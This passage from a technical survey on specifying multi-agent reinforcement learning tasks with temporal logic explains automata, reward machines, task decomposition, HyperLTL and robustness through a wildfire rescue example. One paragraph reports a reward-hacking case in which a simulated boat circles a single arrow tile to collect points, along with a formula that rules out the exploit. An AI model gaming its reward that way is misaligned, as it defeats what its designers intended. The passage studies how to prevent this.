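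They also point out that formulas can refer to history, which a Markov reward cannot always do. If a robot must go from $s$ to $t$ and then back to $s$, $\mathsf{F}(t \wedge \mathsf{F}\,s)$ expresses the order directly. Designers can build long specifications from short ones. Each formula has an exact meaning, so people who disagree about whether a run meets it can check the trace.

A single formula also needs no numerical weights. Under the wildfire reward, extinguishing two fires cancelled the penalty for sending the medic into a burning cell. Under the formula, one such entry makes the run fail, whatever else the agents achieve. But the formula does not distinguish between failures, so rescuing both victims but leaving one fire burning counts the same as doing nothing.

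Alechina and Logan argue that declarative specifications also reduce reward hacking. Their example is a simulated boat that should sail around a course. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the correct direction, and it learns to move back and forth over one arrow. Part of their replacement for this reward is the formula $\mathsf{G}(\text{up} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg\text{up}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{right}))$, which requires the boat to reach the "right" arrow before it returns to the "up" arrow. This rules out the exploit, but the formula is also true if the boat never reaches an arrow, so the designer must also require it to set off.

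In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis summary with the same title as Jothimurugan and colleagues' tutorial, Ambadkar (2026) warns that formulas are often too coarse or incomplete, which limits their practical value. A formula's exact meaning helps only if the designer wrote down the right requirements.

### Checking a run with an automaton

Software can convert any finite-trace LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one label at a time. The automaton's current state is its only record of the trace so far. Some states are accepting, and the formula is true if the automaton is in one of them when the run ends.

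Take the requirement that the medic stays out of cell f until the fire there is out, and that the fire is eventually put out. The formula $\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_f$ covers both parts. Its automaton has three states:

- **Waiting:** The automaton starts here. It moves to Safe when the firefighter enters f, and to Failed if the medic enters f first. Otherwise it stays in Waiting.
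- **Safe:** The fire is out and the medic did not enter too early. This is the only accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it.
- **Failed:** The medic entered while the cell was burning. The automaton never leaves this state either.

If both agents enter f on the same step, the automaton moves to Safe, because "until" restricts only the earlier steps.

In the two runs below, the medic takes the same path, but the firefighter passes through f only in the first.

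| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic in both runs | a | d | e | e | e | f |
| Firefighter in run 1 | a | b | c | f | i | i |
| Automaton in run 1 | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Firefighter in run 2 | a | d | e | h | i | i |
| Automaton in run 2 | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Failed |

Run 1 ends in Safe and passes, while run 2 ends in Failed. If the medic had stayed at e in run 2, the automaton would have ended in Waiting, and the run would still have failed because nobody put out the fire.

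At step 4 the agents are in the same cells in both runs, but the automaton is in the Safe state in run 1 and the Waiting state in run 2. The automaton's state therefore records the part of the past that a reward based on positions alone could not reflect.

The agents can use this information if the automaton's state becomes part of what they observe. Each combined state is a pair $(s, q)$ of an environment state $s$ and an automaton state $q$. When the agents act, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the automaton reads the label of $s'$ and moves to $q'$. This larger Markov game is called the product game, and its current state contains everything about the past needed to evaluate the formula. The two agents can occupy 81 combinations of cells, so the product game has at most $81 \times 3 = 243$ states.

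The automaton for the whole wildfire formula needs 25 states. It tracks which of the three fires are out and which of the two victims the medic has reached, giving $8 \times 4 = 32$ combinations. Eight of these can occur only through a violation, because the medic has reached the victim at f while f is still burning. The remaining 24 each need a state, and one more state represents failure.

An automaton can be much larger than the formula it is built from. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the time needed to build one grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case, but practical formulas are usually simple enough for existing tools to convert in milliseconds.

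### A reward of 1 at the end

The automaton gives a simple learning signal. The agents receive a reward of 1 if it is in an accepting state when the run ends, and 0 otherwise. Adalat and colleagues prove that the expected reward of a joint policy then equals its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run under that policy makes the formula true. The proof takes one line. If $R$ is the reward for a run,

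$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 \times \Pr(\text{formula true}) + 0 \times \Pr(\text{formula false}) = \Pr(\text{formula true})$$

If a joint policy produces run 1 eight times in ten and run 2 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.8, which is also its chance of satisfying the medic's formula. Agents that maximise the reward therefore maximise the chance of meeting the requirement. Jothimurugan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any specification that can be checked from the first $H$ steps of a run. The equality assumes that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, so ordinary discounting can break it when runs end at different times.

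Adalat and colleagues also include the number of elapsed steps in the combined state. The medic can wait for the firefighter when ten steps remain, but may have to move at once when only one is left. They prove that the agents can then choose their actions from the current combined state alone, and that translating such policies back to the original game leaves every satisfaction probability unchanged.

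The reward is correct but hard to learn from, because agents receive nothing until they complete the whole task. If each agent picks at random from its five actions, the pair will follow the six-step wildfire plan about once in 244 million attempts. Other plans also succeed, but an untrained pair would still usually receive no reward. One common remedy is to give rewards as the automaton moves between its states, which makes the automaton a reward machine. Another is to score how close a run came to satisfying the formula, a measure called robustness.

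Adalat and colleagues use a third method, counterfactual experience replay, to get more information from each recorded run. The training program keeps the agents' moves fixed and recalculates the automaton's states as if it had started in a different state. For example, it can replay the last two steps of run 2 with the automaton starting in Safe. The medic's move into f then earns 1 instead of 0, so the agents learn from one recording that the move earns a reward only after the fire is out. The method works because the automaton's state doesn't affect how the environment responds.

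They tested several learning algorithms on eight tasks with two to four agents. For each task, they picked the algorithm and agent that satisfied the formula most often in a first evaluation, then measured that agent again on new runs. In six of the tasks, the agent's formula was true in more than 90 per cent of the new runs. The lowest result, 50 per cent, came from a game in which each player must collect a coin of its own colour before collecting one of the other player's. The formula is a single "until", $\neg\text{other}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{own}$. A short formula with an exactly matching reward can still be hard to satisfy, particularly when another agent can take the coins.

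### Tasks that never end

A patrol that should continue indefinitely has no last step at which to check the automaton's state. For infinite traces, researchers use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For "return to base again and again", the automaton enters its accepting state each time the agent is at base.

"Eventually settle at base for good" is harder to check because the agent might still leave, so no finite part of the trace shows whether it has settled. If the labels determine the automaton's every move, it cannot check this requirement by counting visits to an accepting state. The automaton must instead be able to guess when the agent has settled and then check the guess.

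*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two parts. Within each part, the label alone determines the next state. The only choice is when to jump from the first part to the second, which happens without reading a label. All the accepting states are in the second part, and the automaton cannot return to the first. Such automata can represent any LTL formula.

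In the settling example, the first part has one state, where the automaton waits. The jump is a guess that the agent will stay at base from now on. The second part has an accepting state, which the automaton keeps visiting while the agent remains at base, and a failure state, which it enters if the agent leaves.

In the product game, the jump is an extra action for the agents responsible for the formula, so they learn when to take it as they learn their other actions. If an agent jumps too early, the automaton may reject a run that satisfied the formula, but it never accepts a run that violated the formula. Hammond and colleagues show that, with well-timed jumps, the probability of acceptance equals the probability of satisfying the formula in the original game.

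### Almanac

Hammond and colleagues' algorithm, Almanac, was the first multi-agent learning method for full LTL with proofs that it converges to a correct result. It takes several formulas $\varphi^1, \ldots, \varphi^m$, and the designer gives each a weight $w_j$. The agents look for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\varphi^j)$$

where $\Pr^{\pi}(\varphi^j)$ is the probability that a run under $\pi$ makes $\varphi^j$ true. Each formula has its own automaton, and the combined state records all of them. The program never builds the full product game. It updates the automata as the agents act, and the agents do not need to know the environment's transition probabilities.

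**Discounting only when a reward arrives.** Almanac pays 1 each time an automaton visits an accepting state. An accepted run has infinitely many such visits, so the rewards need discounting to keep their sum finite. Ordinary discounting would favour agents that reach accepting states quickly over agents that reach them more reliably. Almanac instead multiplies later rewards by a factor $\gamma_V$, a number between 0 and 1, only after a visit to an accepting state. Time that passes without a visit costs nothing. The total for a run is then

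$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma_V} \;\text{ with infinitely many visits}, \qquad \frac{1-\gamma_V^{\,f}}{1-\gamma_V} \;\text{ with } f \text{ visits}$$

A run that visits accepting states only finitely many times violates the formula but still earns some reward, so $\gamma_V$ must be close enough to 1. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula in half its runs and never visits an accepting state in the rest, while policy B makes exactly ten such visits in every run and so never satisfies the formula.

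| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Value at $\gamma_V = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma_V = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| B | 0 | 6.5 | 9.6 |

With $\gamma_V$ at 0.9, the agents would prefer B, which never does what the designer asked. In this example, any value above about 0.933 gives the right order. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable $\gamma_V$ always exists, but how high it must be depends on the environment, which the designer does not know in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a related limit that Alur and colleagues proved in 2021. For some formulas about infinite traces, no discounted reward makes the right policy optimal in every environment.

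Standard learning algorithms run into a problem because there is no discounting between visits. In Hammond and colleagues' example, an agent can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which reaches the goal one time in ten and otherwise leads to a dead end. With $\gamma_V = 0.9$, both actions have a true value of 1, because an agent that waits can still go later. If the agent goes twice and happens to succeed both times, its estimate for going rises to 1.45. If it then waits five times, its estimate for waiting rises to 1.036, because waiting appears to lead back to a valuable state.

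With further experience, the estimate for going falls back to 1. The estimate for waiting can never fall, because the algorithm updates it using a maximum that includes the estimate itself. The agent therefore waits forever and never reaches the goal. Almanac avoids this by postponing each update until a reward arrives or the agents reach a state with an estimated value of zero.

LTL also doesn't reward agents for acting quickly, since an "eventually" formula is satisfied whether the event happens after ten steps or a million. Almanac therefore learns a second set of values with ordinary discounting and uses it only to choose between policies that satisfy the formulas equally well.

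**Local and global optima.** Almanac converges to different solutions depending on how the agents store their policies. If each agent stores only its own policy, the agents approach an equilibrium that may not be the best one. The two robots, for example, stayed at separate sites when they could have earned more together.

To reach the global optimum, every agent stores the complete joint policy. The agents share a source of random numbers, so they all draw the same joint action, and each carries out its own part. This takes more memory and computation, and it makes the team almost a single agent controlling many bodies.

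Both results describe what happens as training continues indefinitely, and they allow for an error that disappears only if the policies are flexible enough. They also assume that every combined state can be reached from every other, whatever the agents' policies. Without restarts, a permanent state such as Failed would violate this assumption because nothing leads out of it, but Almanac restarts its training runs at random.

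Sampled runs cannot confirm that an "always" formula is true, because a violation may occur after the last observed step. Hammond and colleagues therefore used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities from a complete description of a game. They generated random games with 2 to 1,024 states, one to five agents and one or two formulas, and trained Almanac for 5,000 episodes on each. PRISM then calculated how far the learned policies fell short of the best possible result.

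PRISM finished within 12 hours and 16 GB of memory for 75 of the 100 combinations of game size, number of agents and number of formulas, but for none with 1,024 states. With one formula, the average shortfall was about 0.22, so agents that could have satisfied a formula in 90 per cent of runs would typically have satisfied it in about 68 per cent. With two formulas, the average shortfall in the weighted sum was about 0.19. Shortfalls for individual combinations ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 and were not consistently larger in larger games.

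These shortfalls do not contradict the convergence proof, which puts no limit on how long convergence takes. But they are large for such small games, and a designer could not use the proof to predict how well agents will do after a realistic amount of training. Hammond and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

### Weights return with several formulas

Almanac's objective has a weight for each formula. A single formula needs no weight, but a designer who splits a task into several must again decide how much each requirement matters.

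Suppose the wildfire designer writes one formula for putting out the fires and another for rescuing the victims, then compares three plans. Plan A does both jobs in 40 per cent of runs and neither in the rest. Plan B always puts out the fires and never rescues anyone. Plan C puts out the fires but rescues no one in half its runs, and rescues the victims but doesn't put out the fires in the other half.

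| Plan | Both requirements in one formula | Weights 0.5 for fires, 0.5 for victims | Weights 0.3 for fires, 0.7 for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, abandoning the victims scores higher than the only plan that ever completes the task, much as it did under the hand-written reward. Giving more weight to the victims puts A ahead of B, but no pair of weights summing to 1 puts A ahead of C. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example, in which no choice of weights makes the best action for the weighted sum the same as the best action for the combined formula.

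They do not consider either form more natural. Weights are useful when the agents cannot meet every requirement in the same run. The combined formula is then false under every policy, so it gives the agents nothing to learn from, while a weighted sum still rewards them for meeting some of the requirements. Weights are also easier to interpret than points because they apply to probabilities. Equal weights mean that the designer would accept a chance of rescuing the victims that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a chance of putting out the fires that is one percentage point higher.

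## How is a team's formula divided among its agents?

The product game for the wildfire task tracks both agents' cells together with the automaton's state. The number of combinations is manageable for two agents on nine cells, but each further agent multiplies it. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a 10 by 10 grid on which each agent has five actions. A learner that stores an estimated return for every combination of the agents' positions and actions needs 500 values for one agent, 250,000 for two and 125 million for three, and it needs a separate set for each state of the automaton. Neary and colleagues put the total for one three-agent task at about two billion.

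The automaton can grow just as fast. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) points out that a central automaton must distinguish every combination of the agents' progress. If ten robots each work through five stages at their own pace, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly ten million, whereas ten separate automata with five states each need only 50 states in total.

A single automaton also does not specify which agent should do what. If it rewards every agent when the whole task is finished, the agents face the same credit assignment problem as with any team reward. Dividing the task gives each agent a smaller problem and a reward for its own part, but completing all the parts must complete the task the designer specified.

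### Projecting a reward machine

A reward machine, the kind of automaton that pays rewards as it moves, has a set of states $U$, a starting state, a set of events $\Sigma$ such as "button pressed", and a function that gives the next state for each state and event. Neary and colleagues use machines that pay only when the task is complete. If $F$ is the set of states in which it is complete, the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$ is

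$$\sigma(u,u') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \notin F \text{ and } u' \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose agent 1 must press a button to stop a conveyor belt before agent 2 may cross the belt to a goal. Nothing physically prevents agent 2 from crossing early. The team's machine moves from Start to Stopped when the event *button* occurs, and from Stopped to Done when *goal* occurs.

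To divide this machine, the designer lists the events that each agent can observe. Software builds a smaller machine for each agent, called a projection, by removing the moves that the agent cannot observe and merging the states they connected. If the same event leads from a merged state to two different states, the software merges those two as well, so that each event leads to only one next state.

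| Machine | Observed events | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Team | *button*, *goal* | Start → Stopped on *button*, Stopped → Done on *goal* |
| Agent 1 | *button* | Start → Stopped/Done on *button* |
| Agent 2 | *button*, *goal* | Start → Stopped on *button*, Stopped → Done on *goal* |
| Agent 2, unable to observe the button | *goal* | Start/Stopped → Done on *goal* |

Agent 1 receives its reward as soon as it presses the button, because later events are not part of its task. Agent 2's machine is the same as the team's, so it gives a reward only if the crossing happens after the button press.

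### When the parts add up to the whole

Software checks a division by running the agents' machines side by side. An event that only one agent observes moves only that agent's machine. A shared event, such as *button*, must move the machines of all the agents that observe it, or none of them. Neary and colleagues require this combination to be bisimilar to the team's machine, which means that each can match every move of the other, and that after matching moves the task is complete in both or in neither.

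When the condition holds, completing every part is equivalent to completing the whole. For any sequence of events $\xi$,

$$\mathcal{R}(\xi) = 1 \iff \mathcal{R}_i(P_i(\xi)) = 1 \text{ for every agent } i$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(\xi) = 1$ means that the sequence completes the team's machine, and $P_i(\xi)$ is the part of the sequence that agent $i$ observes.

The conveyor task passes the check if both agents observe the button. If agent 2 does not observe it, the sequence *goal*, *button* completes both agents' machines, even though agent 2 crossed the belt while it was moving. The team's machine does not accept that sequence, so the check fails. The designer can then let agent 2 observe the button and run the check again.

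The check can be stricter than necessary. If a locked gate kept agent 2 off the belt until the button was pressed, *goal* could never occur before the button press, and agent 2 would not need to observe the button. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes the check by adding such causal facts to both the team's machine and the combined parts before comparing them.

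### Training each agent alone

Once the division passes, each agent can train without its teammates. Whenever an agent would need a teammate to confirm a shared event, the training program supplies the confirmation with probability 0.3. Agent 2 therefore trains with a simulated partner that presses the button after about three steps on average. In the real team, the agents communicate to confirm shared events.

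Neary and colleagues compared this method with three others: a central learner that controlled the whole team, independent learners that treated their teammates as part of the environment, and hierarchical learners that chose among subtasks while learning how to carry out each one. The independent and hierarchical learners had extra memory that recorded the task's progress.

In a rendezvous task, the agents had to stand at their meeting points at the same time before going to separate goals. With two agents, those using the divided machines learned a successful joint policy more than ten times faster than the central learner, though the hierarchical learners did slightly better. With ten agents, those using the divided machines quickly learned to complete the task, while neither the independent nor the hierarchical learners completed it within the training limit.

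Another task had three agents and a chain of buttons. Agent 1 pressed a yellow button so that agent 2 could reach and press a green one, which let agent 3 join agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 then pressed a red button together, which opened agent 1's path to the goal. Agents with divided machines finished about 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners, probably because the subtasks available to those learners excluded the best routes.

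These results show how much a good division helps, but the designer had already worked out the order of the steps and which agents needed to know about each one. The imaginary partners were also reliable, so an agent trained this way has no experience of a teammate that is slow or never arrives.

Neary and colleagues also bound the team's chance of success. If $V_i$ is the chance that agent $i$ completes its part while the whole team acts, the team's chance $V$ satisfies

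$$\max\left\{0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i - (N-1)\right\} \leq V \leq \min_i V_i$$

If two agents each succeed with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with probability between 0.8 and 0.9. With ten such agents, the lower bound falls to zero. Each of the ten would need to succeed with probability 0.99 to guarantee the team a probability of at least 0.9.

### Deriving the machines from a goal

Writing a team machine by hand becomes difficult as tasks get longer. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generate the machines from a goal in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). An LTL formula describes a run, whereas an ATL formula states what a group of agents can bring about. The formula

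$$\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\; \varphi\;\mathsf{U}\;\psi$$

means that group $A$ has a strategy that eventually makes $\psi$ true and keeps $\varphi$ true until then. For the three-button task, the designer only has to write $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\; \text{true}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{goal}$, where $A$ is the whole team.

The method has four steps:

1. The designer supplies the formula and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists high-level actions such as "press the yellow button", their effects, and the facts that each agent can observe. For the three-button task it has five states, while the agents' positions alone have a million combinations.
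2. A model checker called MCMAS searches the model for a strategy that achieves the goal. Each agent must act the same way in any two states it cannot tell apart.
3. The program turns the strategy into a team machine, using the effects of each high-level action as events.
4. It merges the states that each agent cannot tell apart, which gives that agent its own machine.

The agents then learn the detailed movements that the model leaves out.

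The designer no longer has to work out the sequence of steps or check the division. Since every machine comes from the same strategy, Varricchione and colleagues can prove that the agents' combined machines give the same rewards as the team's machine on any sequence of events that follows that strategy. The formula can also include a condition to maintain along the way, a case Neary and colleagues did not consider. If the team has no suitable strategy in the model, the designer finds out before training begins.

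On the three-button task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents learned about as fast with the generated machines as with Neary and colleagues' hand-written ones. A team of 25 agents also learned the rendezvous, but MCMAS took 23 hours to find the team's strategy.

In a harder test, two agents moving through a continuous space had to catch three moving targets in a set order, the last one together. Agents with generated machines learned the task. A centrally trained pair that received the same rewards without a machine never completed it in testing. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from dividing the task and how much from tracking progress through it.

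A generated machine can also be stricter than the goal requires. In a single-agent test, an agent had to bring coffee and mail to an office without breaking decorations. The hand-written machine let it collect the two in either order, but the generated one required the mail first because that was the strategy MCMAS had found. A designer who did not care about the order could end up with an agent that takes a longer route.

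The designer's effort shifts to getting the abstract model right. If the model includes a step from one state to another, the agents must be able to carry out that step from every real situation the first state represents. Varricchione and colleagues assume the designer has such a model, but acknowledge that a useful one may not exist.

### Requirements that do not divide

Part of the wildfire formula is as easy to divide as the conveyor task. The medic must stay out of cell f until the firefighter has been there, so the medic's machine needs only the shared event "fire at f out".

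Neary and colleagues require the agents to be able to identify each shared event by combining what they know separately. The rule that the agents must stay within two cells of each other fails this requirement. At the start, both agents are in cell a. The medic knows only its own cell, so it cannot rule out that the firefighter is at i, which would be out of range. The firefighter likewise cannot rule out that the medic is out of range. Both agents would therefore report a possible violation while standing in the same cell, and their combined reports would be treated as a real one.

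Giving each agent the other's position would solve this problem but bring back the joint state the designer wanted to avoid. Varricchione and colleagues' method does not solve it either, because the method assumes every agent can observe when the team breaks a condition it has to maintain.

Division can also fail when one agent's movement affects another's. Neary and colleagues assume that an agent's movement depends only on its own position and action, which is false if agents can block one another in a corridor. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) instead learn the division and the policies at the same time, and report success even when the agents' movements depend on one another.

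In *Learning reward machines in cooperative multi-agent tasks*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo have the agents learn the reward machines for their subtasks. The designer does not have to write them, but a machine inferred from a faulty signal would probably reproduce the fault.

### Keeping one automaton for the team

A team can also share an automaton without dividing it. ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2022) turned to this approach in *Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* after separate automata failed. In their example, two agents had to press buttons a and b simultaneously before going to their own goals. If agent 2's formula only required it to wait for button a and then go to its goal, agent 2 could satisfy the formula without pressing b, and agent 1 could then never satisfy its own formula.

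In their method, every agent keeps a synchronised copy of the same automaton. An agent learns from its own state and the automaton's state, so it doesn't have to store the joint state. All agents receive the same reward when the automaton makes an accepting move. The designer doesn't need to decide which agent does what, because a change in the automaton's state shows every agent that one of them has completed a step.

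This does not fully solve the range problem in the wildfire task. The shared automaton can record that the agents are too far apart, but an agent that observes only its own cell and the automaton's state still lacks the information to determine which way to move to stay in range.

ElSayed-Aly and Feng tested pairs of agents on the button task, a flag-collection task and a rendezvous task. They compared their method with independent learners given hand-written rewards of 2 for intermediate steps and 10 for reaching a goal. The independent learners failed to converge on the flag task, while the agents with the shared automaton succeeded. Both methods converged on the rendezvous task, with higher average returns under the shared automaton. However, ElSayed-Aly and Feng rescaled each method's returns to its own range from 0 to 1, so the curves can't be used to compare directly how often the teams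 finished.

How a formula was written also affected learning. In the button task, a formula whose automaton had only one accepting move gave all-or-nothing rewards, and agents learned better from a slightly looser formula with five accepting moves. To get more accepting moves, ElSayed-Aly and Feng wrote $g_1 \vee \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,g_1$, which is equivalent to $\mathsf{F}\,g_1$. A designer who uses this method may therefore have to adjust a formula to help the agents learn, even after settling what it should mean.

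Eappen and Jagannathan combine private and shared tracking. In their warehouse example, robots work separately but must gather at the same time for inspection. Each robot keeps its own copy of the automaton and makes progress on its private goals independently. The robots coordinate only on shared goals and at points where they must all choose the same next task.

### One set of policies for many formulas

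The methods above usually require new training for each new formula. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains policies that receive the task as an input. A pretrained network converts each agent's automaton into a list of numbers, and every agent sees the lists for the whole team. When an agent completes a step, its automaton shrinks to the remaining part of its task.

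The test environment was a grid with numbered tokens in rooms whose doors opened only while an agent stood on a matching button. Each agent received a task such as "reach token 6, then token 8", and the team succeeded only if everyone finished. The automata for the training tasks had at most five states. On new tasks of the same type in one layout, teams of two succeeded about 82 per cent of the time and teams of four about 74 per cent. When the automata had up to ten states, the success rate for teams of two fell to 52 per cent.

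The agents learned to hold doors for one another. In one run, an agent with no task of its own opened a door so that its teammate could take a shortcut. The formulas did not specify this help, which emerged because the reward depended on the whole team. The method assumes that every agent can observe the full state of the environment. The formulas describe only individual tasks, so a designer cannot use them to require two agents to act together.

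*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) adds operators for such requirements. "$\alpha$ Req $\beta$" means that $\beta$ must happen before $\alpha$ first does, or at the same step. The medic's rule $\neg\mathit{med}_f\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathit{ff}_f$ becomes $\mathit{med}_f$ Req $\mathit{ff}_f$. "Sync" requires a given number of agents to meet a condition at the same step, while "Async" lets them meet it at different times.

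SpecMAGIC breaks each formula into short subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid. A central planner searches for a compatible order and assigns the subtasks to agents. Because the agents' policies are already trained to carry out single subtasks, a new formula needs a new plan but no further training.

Guo and colleagues tested teams of three agents that moved among coloured regions using distance sensors. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the formula, and includes the automata-conditioned method only for tasks it could handle. The longer tasks required more subtasks than the tasks used to train that method.

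| Requirements | SpecMAGIC, familiar tasks | SpecMAGIC, longer tasks | Automata-conditioned, familiar tasks | Automata-conditioned, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks only | 95% | 96% | 21% | 4% |
| With required order between agents | 94% | 84% | – | – |
| With required numbers of agents | 95% | 94% | – | – |
| With both | 91% | 83% | – | – |

The automata-conditioned policies did far worse here than in their own test environment. They were designed for agents that see the full state, but the agents here had only partial observations, so the gap does not isolate the value of planning.

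The evidence that the planner reduces the search is clearer. With five agents, an automaton for the whole formula had about 1,800 states on average, while the planner explored about 10 combinations of progress. With ten agents, Guo and colleagues could not finish building the automaton, which exceeded 118,000 states, while the planner explored about 13 combinations and took under nine seconds. Success rates fell slightly as teams grew, and fell further when a team was larger than the one its policies were trained in.

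Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the whole formula, but the agents can still fail to carry it out. With both kinds of requirement, 7 to 8 per cent of runs ended in a violation. The planner controls when each agent moves on to its next subtask, so the team depends on central coordination throughout the run.

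## Can a formula express how agents should depend on one another?

Two of the wildfire rules, on communication range and on burning cells, concern both agents at once. Ordinary LTL can express them if every label records both agents' positions. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that Clarkson and colleagues introduced in 2014, instead uses a separate trace for each agent and relates the traces. Hsu and colleagues built their learning method, HypRL, on HyperLTL.

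### "For all" and "there exists"

Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPOLE*, introduce the idea with two statements about whole numbers:

$$\forall x\;\forall y\;\,(x<y) \qquad\qquad \forall x\;\exists y\;\,(x<y)$$

The first statement means that every number is smaller than every number, which is false. The second means that for every number there is a larger one, which is true. The only difference is that in the second, the choice of $y$ may depend on $x$.

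HyperLTL puts the same quantifiers in front of traces. Let $\tau_1$ be the firefighter's trace, $\tau_2$ the medic's, and $\psi$ all the wildfire requirements joined with "and". A subscript on each proposition names its trace, so the medic's rule for cell f becomes $\neg f_{\tau_2}\,\mathsf{U}\,f_{\tau_1}$. The formula $\forall\tau_1\forall\tau_2\,\psi$ means that every path the firefighter might take works with every path the medic might take. Hsu and colleagues use the weaker $\forall\tau_1\exists\tau_2\,\psi$, which means that for every path the firefighter might take, the medic has some path that works with it.

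Rafieioskouei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that the agents must stay within two cells of each other until the firefighter reaches i. Each agent has two possible paths.

| | Medic a–d–g–d–d | Medic a–b–e–f–i |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter a–b–c–f–i | Fails: four cells apart at step 2 | Works |
| Firefighter a–b–e–h–i | Works | Works |

Three of the four pairs work, so the "for all, for all" version scores 0.75. The "for all, there exists" version scores 1, because the medic's second path works with both of the firefighter's paths.

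A team can score 1 and still sometimes break the rule. If each agent independently picked one of its two paths at random, a quarter of their runs would break it. The formula is true because a suitable path exists for the medic, but the designer also needs the medic to take it.

"All" must cover only the traces that the learned policies produce. If $\tau_1$ covered every possible path through the grid, the wildfire formula would be false whatever the medic did, because the firefighter could stand still and never put out a fire.

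### Choosing one trace in response to another

A Skolem function, named after the logician Thoralf Skolem, supplies the thing that "there exists" promises. For the statement about numbers, $f(x) = x + 1$ gives a larger number for every $x$. For the wildfire task, the function takes the firefighter's trace and returns a trace for the medic. The formula then becomes

$$\exists f\;\forall\tau_1\;\;\psi(\tau_1, f(\tau_1))$$

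This gives the agents something to learn. The firefighter learns a policy, and the medic learns a function that responds to the firefighter's path.

In logic, a Skolem function may use the firefighter's entire trace, including future moves, but a medic can respond only to past moves. Suppose the rule were that both agents must always be in the same cell. The formula for this rule is true because every firefighter's trace has an identical medic's trace. But no medic can reliably follow the rule, because the agents move simultaneously. If the firefighter chooses at random between b and d, the medic learns the choice one step too late. HypRL builds the medic's policy from the firefighter's path so far, so it can learn only responses that need no foresight.

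### Do ordinary rewards demand too much?

Hsu and colleagues argue that existing methods, whether they use ordinary rewards or LTL, often miss the best policies because they implicitly use the "for all, for all" form. On this view, the methods search for paths that work in every combination and miss plans in which one agent adapts to the other.

The argument does not hold for the usual multi-agent setting. An ordinary reward depends on pairs of paths that occur together in a run. A medic that can see the firefighter may also respond to its position. In the example above, a medic that always takes its second path never goes out of range, so a reward that penalises being out of range favours that medic. The pair that fails incurs no penalty because it never occurs.

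LTL does not require every combination either, provided that one trace records the whole team. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Liu and Belta, 2022) uses a single formula for a team of robots. The formula can include shared jobs, which count as finished only when all the responsible robots work on them in the same place at the same time. The robots could see one another's states during training, but each knew only its own state once deployed.

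HypRL's reward supports the same conclusion. After introducing the Skolem functions, the method combines the agents' traces into one sequence of joint states and scores $\psi$ on that sequence. The quantifiers are gone by then, so a given joint run earns the same reward under either form. They can still affect what information each agent's policy receives.

The points for fires and rescues are also a simpler explanation for the medic's pacing between a and d, the example Hsu and colleagues use to motivate their method. Swapping the two values reverses the ranking of the two plans without changing any quantifier.

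HyperLTL expresses more than LTL when a requirement compares runs that cannot happen together. For example, a designer might want a drone's route to keep its target secret. For every run in which the drone inspects site A, there must then be another that looks the same to an outsider but in which it inspects site B. No single run is enough to check this requirement, however detailed its labels are.

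### Measuring how nearly a run satisfies a formula

HypRL rewards agents for robustness, the measure of how far a run satisfies or violates a formula. The designer writes each basic fact as a comparison $f(s) < c$, where $f$ is some measurement of the state and $c$ is a threshold. The robustness of the fact is $c - f(s)$, and the following rules extend it to longer formulas:

| Formula | Robustness |
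|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ | The value of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | The smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | The larger of the two values |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | The smallest value of $\varphi$ at any step |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | The largest value of $\varphi$ at any step |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | For each step, the smaller of $\psi$'s value there and $\varphi$'s lowest value before it; then the largest of these results |

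A positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it does not. Zero leaves the question open.

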